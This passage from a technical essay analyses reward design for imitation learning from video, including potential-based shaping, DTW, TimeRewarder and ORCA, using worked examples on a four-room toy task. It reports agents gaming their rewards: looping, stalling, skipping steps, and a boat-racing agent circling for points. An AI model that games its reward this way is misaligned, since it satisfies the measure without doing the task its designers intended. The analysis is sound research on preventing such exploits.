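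Suppose the episode in the ring ends as soon as the agent completes the sequence. The finisher now stops after four steps with a total of 6b, while the late finisher still collects 10b. Over 125 steps, an agent that waits in room 2 and enters room 3 at the last moment collects 248b. So the cumulative bonus, which removed the incentive to wait in fixed-length episodes, now encourages waiting.

Imitation learning has long had the same problem. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied methods that train a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. The agent's reward for a step rises with q, the classifier's estimated probability that the step came from the expert. One common reward is −log(1 − q), which is never negative, and another is log q, which is never positive.

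In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal. With the positive reward, the step from state 1 to state 2 earns a reward of about 0.30, the step to the goal about 0.48, and the step back almost nothing. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's return is about 0.77 and the other agent's is about 1.06, because the other agent collects the 0.30 reward twice.

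Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work out when looping earns more reward than finishing, even if the classifier is perfect. Their agent earns R for each expert action and 0 for any other. It copies the expert until one step before the goal, then alternates between wrong and right actions without finishing. At that point, the expert's last step is worth R, while the loop is worth R · γ/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. The loop is worth more if γ is above about 0.618. At 0.9 it is worth 4.7 times as much as finishing, and at 0.99 about 50 times. The calculation assumes the loop can continue indefinitely, so a time limit would reduce the advantage.

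Negative rewards create the opposite incentive, since an agent can avoid further penalties by ending the episode. This helps if the only way to end the episode is to complete the task. But in one of Jena and colleagues' simulated tasks, the agent is supposed to open a red door and then a blue one, and the episode ends when it opens the blue door, even if the red one is still closed. The quickest way to end the episode is to skip the red door. In another task, the agent can end the episode by walking into lava. When Jena and colleagues tested tasks like these, with more than one possible ending, agents with the negative reward settled on poor behaviour.

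An agent can do well without learning anything from the demonstration. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with one that always output 0.5, so a simulated hopping robot received the same positive reward at every step. Because a fall ended the episode, the robot learned to stay up and reached about a third of the expert's score. Jena and colleagues found that a constant negative reward was enough for an agent to learn simple grid tasks that end only at the goal. Good performance in such environments is therefore weak evidence that the matching reward works.

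Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of implicitly setting it to zero. With the positive reward and no correction, a simulated robot arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly. Jena and colleagues object that this treats all endings alike. If the expert's episodes always end at the goal, the learned reward for ending may also lead the agent to end the episode in the lava. They propose a reward that can be positive or negative, log q − log(1 − q). In their idealised case, where expert actions earn R and others earn −R, neither looping nor stopping early beats the expert. This result depends on a classifier that reliably recognises expert actions.

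The DTW reward is minus the DTW cost, so it is never positive, but it gives an agent less reason to quit than some other negative rewards do because the alignment must match every demonstration frame even if the episode is short. An agent that ends its episode after one step in room 0 has a DTW cost of 4, which is more than the staller's 3, and it incurs all of that cost in that one step. Under segment matching, which compares each step separately, the same agent would have a cost of zero. Quitting still earns a higher DTW reward than going the wrong way round, since the reverser has a cost of 6.

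Subtracting a constant from the bonus does not fully solve the problem either. If the agent received b · (p(t) − 3), waiting before room 3 would always lower its total reward. But if the episode ended on completion, the finisher would total −6b, while quitting after one step would total −3b − 4. Quitting would therefore score higher if b were above 4/3.

A separate reward for completing the task can outweigh the value of waiting if it is large enough. For an agent in room 2 that expects to collect 2b at every future step, the reward has to exceed 20b with a discount factor of 0.9, or 200b with a discount factor of 0.99.

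Jia and Chen (2026), in *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning*, describe the same kind of failure in longer robot tasks, where agents stay near partly solved states that earn high reward. Their method keeps the fastest successful time found so far for each starting situation and pays

success reward × (1 + min(fastest time / time taken, 1))

If the fastest success took 40 steps, an agent that takes 80 gets 1.5 times the basic success reward, and one that takes 40 gets twice the basic reward. The speed bonus is limited, so a generous reward for intermediate states could still outweigh it. Jia and Chen also replay the fastest successes during training, which helps the agent repeat them. Across 30 simulated tasks, the combined method had the highest overall success rate and the shortest completion times of the methods they compared. But it needs a signal that the task has succeeded, and a single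 video doesn't provide one for the agent's own episodes.

### Ending bad episodes early

A designer can also defend against reward hacking by ending the episode early. If rewards are positive, the agent loses everything it would have earned later. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that is a discounted total of up to 100. If rewards are negative, ending the episode early would let the agent escape its penalties.

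*DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements, ended episodes when the character made unwanted contact with the ground. Without this rule, characters could fall over and still collect partial credit by making the right limb movements while lying down. *DeepMimic* found early termination crucial for many skills. Starting episodes at different points in the recording was also important. Characters that always began at the same point often failed to reproduce the movement, even though they seemed to achieve a similar return to those with varied starting points.

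*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) combines early termination with a reward that contains little information about order. Its encoder learns to map all frames of a movement to almost the same point, so every frame of a walking clip earns the maximum reward. An agent could in principle repeat a small part of the clip and score as well as one that copied all of it. But the encoder receives the last five frames and a marker for the phase of the movement, which make a frozen pose easier to detect. The episode also ends if the body strays too far from the reference motion.

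In a later test, Rho and colleagues had humanoids reach a goal, sometimes while moving in a requested style. They report that agents trained with ASE, an earlier method, often stood still because their reward stayed positive. One part of the reward depended on distance to the goal, and the other on whether the agent had selected the right style command. An agent that stood still 10 metres away and sent the right command would receive about 1.08 per step, out of a maximum of 2. Every method in the comparison ended episodes when the humanoid fell, but that rule doesn't prevent an agent from standing still.

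The test for ending an episode has to detect the exploit. *DeVI* (2026), which uses generated videos to train simulated hands to handle objects, checks both the joints and the object's path in the image to decide when to end an episode. A similar check could catch the arm that pushes the bottle without picking up the stick, because the stick would stay behind. *DeVI* gives efficient training as the reason for the rule, since ending hopeless episodes early saves simulation time.

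In the ring, a check against the nearest demonstration frame would never end an episode, because every room appears in the demonstration. A check against a timetable would end too many. If the agent had to stay within one room of where the finisher would be at the same step, the check would stop the skipper at step 2, but it would also stop the late finisher at step 4 and wouldn't stop the reverser until step 7.

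A timer based on ordered progress works better here. If the agent has five steps to reach each new frame in order, the late finisher finishes just in time, while the skipper, the reverser and the staller all run out of time. In a 125-step episode with the ordered bonus, this timer would reduce the staller's bonus from 124b to 6b. The finisher would still earn 369b, as long as completing the sequence stops the timer but doesn't end the episode. On a real task, the designer would have to allow enough time for the slowest move between frames that a competent agent might need, and an agent could still wait for nearly that long at every frame.

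## When does paying for progress leave the intended behaviour best?

Unlike a cumulative bonus, a difference payment rewards only changes in progress, so the agent earns nothing by standing still, however far it has come. This discourages some kinds of reward hacking, but only if the agent loses as much by retreating as it earned by advancing. Potential-based shaping, one kind of difference payment, provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged because it adds the same total to every behaviour's return. For the same reason, it cannot repair a reward that already favours the wrong behaviour.

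### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

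Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a rider who moves along a row of positions to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and each move gives −1. With an extra reward of 3 for moving in the right direction, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1. Going forward and back gives 1 in total, so without discounting or a time limit, the rider always gains by making one more round trip before finishing. If moving back also gives an extra −3, each round trip loses 2 and the rider does best to go straight to the goal.

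The four-room example has the same flaw if progress is the room number and the agent earns 1 for each room it advances but loses nothing for moving back. The circler earns 6 and the finisher earns 3, because the circler returns from room 3 to room 0 without penalty and collects the same rewards again.

### Why the payments cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their solution uses a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

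F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a trajectory s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + γ²[γΦ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₂) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₂), so the two cancel. The same happens at every later state, and mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. After T states, only two terms remain:

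γ^(T−1) · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₁)

If the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₁). The agent does not choose its starting state, so the bonus changes the value of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

Klassen's slides prove the theorem by comparing the values of actions with and without the bonus. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. With the bonus, this value becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

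Ng and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other bonuses can still be safe in particular environments. For example, paying only for advances would be safe in a corridor with one-way doors, where the agent cannot go back. According to *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of course notes, later work proved a similar converse under weaker assumptions about how the environment moves between states. The notes also credit Porteus with a 1975 result similar to the main theorem.

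### Paying for progress in the ring

The table compares three ways to reward progress in the four-room example, where the room number measures progress and there is no other reward. The plain-difference bonus is the new room number minus the old one, so it penalizes retreats, but its formula omits the factor γ.

| Trajectory | Advances only, no discounting | Plain differences, γ = 0.9 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9 |
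|---|---|---|---|
| Finisher | 3 | 2.71 | 1.43 |
| Late finisher | 3 | 2.12 | 1.43 |
| Circler | 6 | 2.30 | 1.43 |
| Skipper | 3 | 3.00 | 1.43 |
| Staller | 1 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Reverser | 3 | 1.38 | 0.48 |

Under plain differences, the circler loses 3 when it leaves room 3, and the finisher correctly outscores it. The finisher also outscores the late finisher, which receives its last two rewards later. But the skipper outscores them all, because it collects all three units of progress on its first move. Penalizing retreats stops the agent from looping but not from skipping, since the skipper never retreats.

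The potential-based payment gives the same total to the four agents that end in room 3, although their rewards at individual steps differ. The finisher earns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for its three moves, then loses 0.3 at every step it stays in room 3. If it stayed there forever, these losses would cancel everything it had earned. The staller and the reverser score lower only because the episode stops while they are outside room 3.

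The two difference payments are closely related:

plain difference = potential-based bonus + (1 − γ) · Φ(s′)

The extra term is a small reward at every step for the level of progress reached. If all episodes are long and the same length, the potential-based part hardly affects the ranking, so a reward for the plain difference in progress has the same effect as a weak cumulative bonus. A reward of b for each unit of change is equivalent to a reward per step for the level of b/9 with a discount factor of 0.9, and b/99 with a discount factor of 0.99.

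The plain difference payment therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as the cumulative bonus, on a smaller scale. If the base reward is minus the dynamic time warping (DTW) cost, the skipper overtakes the finisher when b exceeds about 6.6, compared with 0.73 for the level payment. But the finisher's lead over the staller after 125 steps also falls, from about 15.4b to 1.7b. The difference payment also has no workable value of b in the earlier task that combined slow rooms with a five-cell gap, because b would have to be above about 5.7 for the agent to cross the gap and below about 1 for the agent to avoid the shortcut.

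When the episode ends on completion, plain differences have a clear advantage over the level payment because they remove the agent's incentive to put off finishing. With plain differences and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that finishes at once earns 2.71b, while one that waits in room 2 until the end of a 125-step episode earns about 1.90b.

### The base reward decides

A potential-based bonus does not change how the base reward ranks policies, so any hackable pair of policies remains hackable. If a designer adds one to optimal transport (OT), the reverser still has the best return. If the base reward is DTW, the finisher and the late finisher still tie, and the penalty for never finishing is still negligible early in a long episode.

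The bonus can still change how an agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) studied Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state. He compared a learner that receives the bonus with one that receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to each entry for state s. If both have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amount at every update. They also choose actions in the same way under the usual exploration rules, which depend only on the differences between actions' estimated returns.

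A potential is therefore equivalent to an initial guess about which states are valuable. A good guess can help an agent whose search is stuck, but it cannot correct a reward that ranks the wrong behaviour first. A bad guess can slow the search. Wiewiora notes that when initial estimates are below the true values, the time needed to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In the ring, a potential equal to the room number adds 2.7 to the reward for the first move into room 3 and only 0.9 for the move into room 1. The agent's early exploration would favour the shortcut, and the base reward would have to correct this later.

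In *Learning to Run with Reward Shaping from Video Data*, Malysheva, Shpilman and Kudenko (2018) used a video to add a potential-based bonus to a reward that already specified the task. They trained a simulated two-legged runner on a base reward of distance covered minus muscle strain. They recorded the positions of a human runner's knees and feet, relative to the pelvis, from the video. The potential was the sum of a score for each body part, which rose as that part of the simulated runner came closer to its position in the video. After 12 hours of training, the agent with the bonus ran about twice as fast as one trained without it.

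Malysheva and colleagues then replaced the human with a weak simulated runner that had trained for 12 hours. After 12 hours of its own training, the new agent ran about as well as one trained without a bonus, so the bonus had not sped up learning by then. After 20 hours, it did more than twice as well as its demonstrator. This fits the theorem, because the poor demonstration did not stop the agent from improving on it. An agent that learns only from a video has no separate reward for distance covered, so it has no signal for when to depart from the demonstration.

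### Progress that depends on the past

The theorem assumes that the potential depends only on the state. The room number meets this condition, but the number of rooms reached in order does not, because an agent in room 3 may have an ordered count of 3 or 0. Ng and colleagues dealt with this in a grid world where the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Klassen's slides explain that the state includes the flags collected so far, and the potential is an estimate of the steps remaining:

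Φ(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

Here n is the number of subgoals completed, and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. Collecting a flag raises the potential by t/5, and the agent knows how many flags it has.

The payments still telescope even if the agent can't see its ordered progress, because the cancellation works for any sequence of numbers. The ranking of policies doesn't change, but the reward becomes harder to learn from. An agent that has visited rooms 0, 1 and 2 earns a payment when it enters room 3, but one that has visited rooms 0, 3 and 2 earns none for the same move. A learner that sees only the current room has to average the two cases.

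Taking progress from an alignment computed after the episode causes a more serious problem. DTW matches the skipper's first step with frames 0 and 1, so if progress is the latest matched frame, the skipper starts at 1 while the finisher starts at 0. The potential-based total is then 0.43 for the skipper and 1.43 for the finisher. The starting potential depends on what the agent does later, so it is no longer the same for every policy and the theorem does not apply. The difference counts against the skipper here, but it might not in another task.

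### When the episode stops

In a finite episode, the term γ^(T−1) · Φ(s_T) remains, so the agent earns extra reward for ending in a high-potential state. *Reward Shaping* proves a finite-horizon version of the theorem in which the designer subtracts this term at the final step. With that correction, the potential-based rewards sum to zero for every trajectory in the ring.

Without the correction, the bonus rewards the agent for where it is when the episode stops. In the ring, this helps by favouring the finisher over the staller. But in a 125-step episode with a discount factor of 0.9, the remaining term is only about 0.000006 even in room 3, so it hardly matters.

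The correction matters more when the agent can end the episode itself. Suppose each move to the next room takes 20 steps and a fall ends the episode. An agent that falls on reaching room 1 keeps a bonus of 0.9^20, or about 0.12. An agent that goes on to room 3, where the episode also ends, keeps 3 × 0.9^60, or about 0.005. The uncorrected bonus therefore favours falling early. The correction subtracts each agent's remaining potential, which only cancels bonuses it received earlier. A reward for completing the task should be part of the base reward.

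### Paying for each checkpoint once

A designer can also prevent loops by rewarding each stage only once. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a boat-racing game that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. If each target had been rewarded only once, the loop would have earned nothing after the first time around.

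In 2018, Aytar and colleagues trained agents on difficult Atari games using checkpoints from YouTube videos. An agent earned a reward when its screen came close enough to a later checkpoint. Salimans and Chen, also in 2018, used a single demonstration to choose where the agent started. They began near the end of the recorded game and moved the starting point back as the agent improved. This made the next reward easier to reach without rewarding similarity to the recording.

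Suppose rooms 1, 2 and 3 in the ring each give a reward of 1 on the agent's first visit, regardless of order. With a discount factor of 0.9, the circler and the finisher both earn 2.71. The skipper earns only 1, but the reverser earns 2.22, more than the late finisher's 2.12. Rewarding only first visits removes the reward for repeating steps but doesn't enforce their order.

If the agent has to reach the checkpoints in order, the reverser earns 0.59 and the skipper earns nothing. The finisher, the late finisher and the circler now score above all the agents that don't complete the sequence. An agent in room 2 also gains by going on to room 3, however long it has waited. But the rewards stop once the sequence is complete, so the circler still ties with the finisher and the agent has no reason to stay in room 3.

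Reward machines are a general way to write such rules. *About Time* (Majumdar, Raha and colleagues, 2025) describes them as finite-state automata that define rewards based on the agent's history. A machine for the ring could start in state 0, move to state 1 and give a reward of 1 when the agent enters room 1, then wait for room 2 and room 3 in the same way. The agent learns from both the room and the machine state. The machine state supplies the missing list of visited rooms, so the reward is Markov again.

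The machine could also subtract 1 whenever the agent leaves room 3 after finishing, and add it back when the agent returns. The circler's total would then fall to 2.51, below the finisher's 2.71. This is again a plain difference payment, but its measure of progress includes both what the agent has done and where it is.

Ordinary reward machines don't directly handle timing, so Majumdar and colleagues add clocks to them. In one example, a simulated taxi must drive slowly but pick up its passenger before a deadline. In another, two agents make the same moves but wait in different places, and their discounted returns are about 6.4 and 5.1. The timer from the previous section, which gave the agent five steps to reach each new frame, is a rule of this kind. But a robot that has only camera images would also need a detector to signal to the machine when each event occurs, such as the arm gripping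 the stick, and a single demonstration doesn't provide one.

### Learning how far the agent has moved

*TimeRewarder* estimates progress with a neural network. For each task, the network trains on pairs of frames from expert videos and learns to predict the time between them. For frames u and v in a video of T frames, the correct prediction is

d(u, v) = (v − u) / (T − 1)

The distance from frame u to frame v is positive if v comes later than u and negative if v comes earlier. While a robot practises, its reward for each step is the network's predicted distance from the previous frame to the current one. An accurate network would therefore give a positive reward for advancing, about zero for stalling and a negative reward for retreating.

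*TimeRewarder* links this reward to potential-based shaping, but the reward it uses is closer to a plain difference in progress, because the predicted distance includes no discount factor while the robot learns with one of 0.99. If the predictions were exact, the reward would slightly favour faster progress rather than be neutral.

*TimeRewarder* tested its method on ten Meta-world tasks. The robot arm had to press a button, pull a lever, slide a plate, remove a nut from a peg, put a ball in a basket, push a kettle with a stick, open a door, open a drawer, open a window, and close a window. Training lasted 200,000 environment steps, with eight runs per task. The paper reports nearly perfect success on nine of the ten tasks. The method also learned faster and reached higher final success than the other methods on nine tasks, and it did better than the simulator's own hand-written reward on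 nine.

However, the robot also received a success reward, weighted at ten times the largest progress reward seen in the first 100 episodes. The success reward specified the task while the progress reward guided the search, as the shaping theorem suggests, so the results are limited evidence about learning from video alone. The paper also describes a test without the success reward, in which the agent began to complete parts of the task. It reports that no run succeeded, but it is unclear whether this refers to *TimeRewarder* or only to a method that imitates inferred actions.

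Two failed attempts illustrate how the learned reward treats unproductive behaviour. In one, the arm grasped the ball but never lifted it, and the reward registered partial progress but not completion. In the other, the arm made the motion of opening a window in the air without touching the handle. Two competing methods rewarded this motion because it looked right, while *TimeRewarder* increased its progress estimate only when the arm interacted with the window. These are single examples chosen to represent success and failure, so they don't show how often the estimates are right.

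A comparison of training methods gives stronger evidence. When the network learned only from pairs in forward order, performance fell sharply on pushing with the stick and on basketball, where failed grasps are common. Training on reversed pairs taught the network what moving backwards looks like, even though every video showed a success.

But the predictions don't necessarily telescope. Suppose the network estimates the move from A to B at +0.02, from B to C at +0.02 and from C back to A at −0.03. A robot that repeats the loop gains 0.01 each time. Ignoring discounting, the rewards around a loop are sure to cancel only if they are differences in a single quantity. *TimeRewarder* says that loops receive low or negative rewards but does not test loops separately. It did test a version that estimates the progress of each frame and rewards the difference between successive estimates. Those rewards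 are sure to cancel, but the version performed worse. The better guidance from pairs of frames seems to have mattered more than guaranteed cancellation in these tasks, where a separate success reward could outweigh the gain from a small loop.

Skipping also remains possible. *TimeRewarder* says that signed distances avoid the problem of skipped frames, but even a network with perfect predictions, trained on the ring's demonstration, would learn a distance of 1 from room 0 to room 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the skipper would earn 1.00 and the finisher 0.90.

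Tasks that revisit the same scene create another difficulty. If the demonstration ended by returning from room 3 to room 0, that move would be one frame forward, but room 0 is also the first frame, three frames back from room 3. A network trained equally often on both pairs would predict their average, one frame back, and the agent would lose reward for completing the task. *TimeRewarder* samples short intervals more often, which would reduce this error. The paper acknowledges the problem and suggests giving the network a sequence of recent frames so that it can distinguish the first visit from the last.

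The method also needs more than one demonstration. The videos in the main tests varied the starting positions of the robot and the objects, which made the comparison harder for OT methods because they work best when the agent and the expert start in nearly the same position. In a separate test on three tasks, the robot's success rate was low when the network had only one video from the simulator. Adding 20 videos of humans doing the same task raised it substantially, although the human videos alone were not enough either.

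## Does rewarding ordered coverage close the gaps?

Huey and colleagues designed a reward called ORCA (ORdered Coverage Alignment). At every step, it multiplies how well the agent has covered the earlier demonstration frames in order by how close the agent is now to the last frame. In the four-room example, the agent that finishes gets the most reward, and agents do not benefit from going the wrong way or waiting. But an agent can still gain by skipping a step that takes a long time and leaves little trace in the images.

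### How ORCA computes the reward

ORCA starts from the same distance matrix as the other methods. It turns each distance into an occupancy score with the exponential described earlier:

P(t, j) = exp(−λ · D(t, j))

An exact match scores 1, and Huey and colleagues call λ the temperature.

Coverage, C(t, j), measures how well the agent has reached frames 0 to j in order by step t. For frame 0, it is the best occupancy score so far. For every later frame,

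C(t, j) = max{ C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) · P(t, j) }

The first term is the coverage the agent had already achieved, so coverage never falls. The second is what the agent gets by matching frame j now. It can't exceed the coverage of the frames before j, so an agent that reaches a late frame without the earlier ones gets little credit.

If N is the last frame of the demonstration, the reward is

r(t) = C(t, N−1) · P(t, N)

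If Huey and colleagues had used C(t, N), the coverage of the whole demonstration, as the reward, an agent that matched the last frame once would keep its full reward after moving away. Multiplying by the agent's current closeness to the last frame gives it a reason to stay there.

The table follows the finisher through the ring at λ = 1.

| Step | Room | Coverage to frame 0 | To frame 1 | To frame 2 | Closeness to frame 3 | Reward |
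|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 4 to 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The skipper is in room 3 from the second step on, so its closeness to frame 3 is also 1. But its coverage to frame 2 is only 0.14, and its reward at each of those steps is also 0.14.

The reward still depends on a history that the agent can't see, and Huey and colleagues leave better learning methods for such rewards to future work. One option is to let the agent observe the row of coverage values. In the recursion, each row depends only on the previous row and the current frame, so the reward would be Markov again, as with a reward machine.

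### A matching that ignores spare frames

Huey and colleagues describe coverage as a probability, but unrolling the recursion gives a simpler reading. Coverage equals exp(−λ · c), where c is the lowest total distance at which the demonstration frames can be matched, in order, with frames from the agent's episode so far. Dynamic time warping (DTW) looks for a similar matching but must also match every agent frame, whereas ORCA ignores unneeded frames.

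This removes the penalty for crossing a gap in the demonstration. In the earlier corridor, where the last two frames were five cells apart, a DTW agent lost reward in every cell between them. An ORCA agent keeps its coverage of the earlier frame after leaving it, and its reward rises from 0.007 to 1 as it approaches the last frame. Sped-up demonstrations have many such gaps, so removing the penalty may account for much of ORCA's advantage on them.

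Pauses in the demonstration also cause less trouble. One agent frame can match any number of identical demonstration frames, so the agent can't gain by waiting where the demonstrator waited, which it could under soft-DTW. But a pause magnifies the effect of an imperfect match. If the agent's best occupancy score for a pose is 0.95 and the demonstrator holds that pose for twenty frames, the agent's coverage falls to 0.95^20, or about 0.36. ORCA is therefore unaffected by the demonstration's pace only when the matches are exact.

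### Scores in the four rooms

The next table gives the undiscounted reward over eight steps.

| Trajectory | Completes the sequence? | ORCA, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finisher | yes | 5.44 |
| Circler | yes | 3.31 |
| Late finisher | yes | 1.64 |
| Slow walker | no | 1.61 |
| Skipper | no | 0.97 |
| Reverser | no | 0.68 |
| Staller | no | 0.37 |

The finisher earns more than every other possible trajectory in the ring, both without discounting and with a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.99. The circler now loses reward whenever it is away from room 3. ORCA also works on the circular demonstration (0, 1, 2, 3, 0), where the nearest-frame bonus failed. An agent that never leaves room 0 earns 0.15 on that demonstration, compared with 4.45 for one that completes the circuit and stays.

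The late finisher and the slow walker score almost the same, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the slow walker scores higher, 0.94 to 0.88. An agent that goes straight to room 2 and stops there (0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) has an undiscounted total of 2.28, which is higher than either. This violates subgoal coverage, because the agent never finishes but outscores one that covers all four rooms in order.

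Raising the temperature λ above about 1.6 corrects this case. Being one room away then earns less, so the late finisher outscores the agent that stops in room 2. But the higher λ also weakens the signal that guides an untrained agent.

Like the cumulative bonus, ORCA needs episodes of fixed length. If the episode ended as soon as the agent entered room 3, an agent in room 2 would receive 0.37 for each step it waited, and waiting would give a higher return than entering room 3 at any discount factor above about 0.63.

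### What the two propositions prove

Huey and colleagues prove one proposition about order and one about coverage. Both compare two nearly identical trajectories at a single time step.

In the ordering case, both trajectories occupy frame j at step t, but the one that has already occupied frame j − 1 gets the higher reward at that step. The proof uses the fact that coverage of a frame can't exceed coverage of the frame before it. Since both trajectories match frame j equally well, multiplying that match by the better coverage of frame j − 1 gives a larger product.

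In the coverage case, both trajectories occupy frame j − 1. One agent stays there, and the other moves closer to frame j than either has been before. The propositions imply that the moving agent gets the higher reward, because its occupancy score for frame j has risen and its coverage of the earlier frames is the same.

The second proof needs an extra assumption. The preprint's version shows that the moving agent has better coverage of frame j and concludes that its reward is higher. But the reward also depends on closeness to the frames after j, and the move can reduce that closeness. Suppose the demonstrator in the ring steps from room 0 into room 1, returns and stays for one more frame (0, 1, 0, 0). An agent that remains in room 0 earns 0.37 at the next step, while one that steps into room 1 earns only 0.14. The second agent earns 1 per step after it returns, so it ends up with more total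 reward despite earning less at first. This case isn't unusual, because many manipulation tasks involve reaching out and coming back.

Even where both propositions hold, we can't use them to compare the total rewards of very different trajectories. For example, the agent that stops in room 2 and the late finisher differ at five of the eight steps, so neither proposition ranks them. The propositions also don't show that the policy with the highest return does the task. To find out whether it does, we have to compare an agent that does a step properly with one that skips it.

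### When skipping still pays

Huey and colleagues do not derive a condition for this, but one follows from their formula. Suppose two agents both reach the last frame and stay there. One leaves out a step and arrives n time steps sooner. Let M be the total distance by which it misses the skipped frames, so that it earns exp(−λM) at every step once it arrives. The careful agent earns some smaller amount v per step while it is still working, and 1 per step afterwards. In a long episode with discount factor γ, skipping pays when

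exp(−λM) > γ^n + (1 − γ^n) · v

In a long demonstration, v is often close to zero, because the careful agent still has many frames to cover and the reward multiplies all their scores. The condition then simplifies to n > λM / log(1/γ). The table shows how many steps an agent has to save at λ = 1.

| Total missed distance M | Share of the reward the skipping agent keeps | Steps it must save, γ = 0.9 | Steps it must save, γ = 0.99 |
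|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 3 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 15 | 150 |

In the ordinary ring, the skipper misses rooms 1 and 2 by a distance of 1 each and saves only two steps, so skipping loses. If each middle room takes 20 steps to get through, the result depends on the discount factor. In a 125-step episode with a factor of 0.9, the skipper earns 1.24 and the careful agent 0.90. With a factor of 0.99, the careful agent wins by 44.1 to 9.6.

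A low discount factor therefore makes this exploit worse, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found with optimal transport (OT) in the basketball task. ORCA gives very little reward for an early step until the agent also gets close to the end, so a short-sighted agent has an incentive to get there quickly.

The size of M depends on the encoder and on how many frames show the difference. If a skipped grasp changes one frame by 0.05, the agent loses almost no reward. But if the object should be in the gripper for the next thirty frames, the same error in each frame adds up to 1.5. The agent therefore loses more reward for skipping an important step when the demonstrator performs it slowly, and less when that part of the video is sped up.

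The cosine distance also limits the penalty. If the encoder's features are never negative, as in the pooled layer just before ResNet50's classifier, the distance between two images is at most 1. So at λ = 1, even a completely different image has an occupancy score of at least 0.37.

### The arm that left the stick behind

The robot arm that pushed the bottle without picking up the stick was an ORCA agent. Huey and colleagues explain its behaviour with a trade-off similar to the one above. An agent can cover every subgoal equally well, which is often slow, or it can quickly reach high coverage of most subgoals and accept lower coverage of a few. The second approach fails if those few are vital to the task.

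Their remedy is to pretrain the arm on the TemporalOT reward for the first 500,000 of its one million training steps, then switch to ORCA for the rest. TemporalOT's timetable encourages the arm to spend equal time on every part of the demonstration. In the stick task, the arm trained with TemporalOT alone moved slowly and did not pick up the stick either. But after the switch to ORCA, the pretrained arm learned to grasp the stick quickly and push the bottle with it.

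Without pretraining, the agent didn't always fail on this task. Its return, as a fraction of the expert's, was 0 with normal-speed demonstrations but 0.46 with sped-up ones. With pretraining, the returns were 0.48 and 1.25.

Pretraining leaves the ORCA reward unchanged, so its success suggests that the problem lay in the search. If leaving the stick behind had been clearly more rewarding, another 500,000 steps of ORCA training might have led the arm back to it. But the trade-off also changes as the agent improves. Grasping takes a clumsy arm many steps and often fails, so skipping it saves a lot of time, whereas a skilled arm can grasp in a few steps. The same reward can therefore favour skipping the grasp early in training and grasping later. Comparing the ORCA returns of the two behaviours would help to settle this, but Huey and colleagues do not report them.

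In a separate test by Fu and colleagues, pretraining mainly saved time, whereas for ORCA it sometimes determined whether the arm learned the task at all. They first trained a door-opening policy to copy the expert's recorded actions and then improved it with TemporalOT. After 100,000 steps, it succeeded in 55 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent for a policy without pretraining. After a million steps, the success rates were 82 and 78 per cent. This kind of pretraining requires recorded actions, so it isn't possible when the only demonstration is a video.

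### Results on the robot arm

Huey and colleagues used sped-up demonstrations in their main test. They trained each agent three times per task and tested the final policy in ten environments. ORCA averaged 0.50 of the expert's return with pretraining and 0.49 without it, compared with 0.11 for TemporalOT.

The table brings together the frame-matching rewards and the Threshold rule, which counts completed subgoals. Humanoid figures are successful steps out of 120.

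| Reward | Typical exploit or failure | Arm, sped-up | Arm, normal speed | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OT | steps in the wrong order | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| DTW | waiting at an early step | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| TemporalOT | moving too slowly to finish | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| Threshold | near misses that pass the test | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
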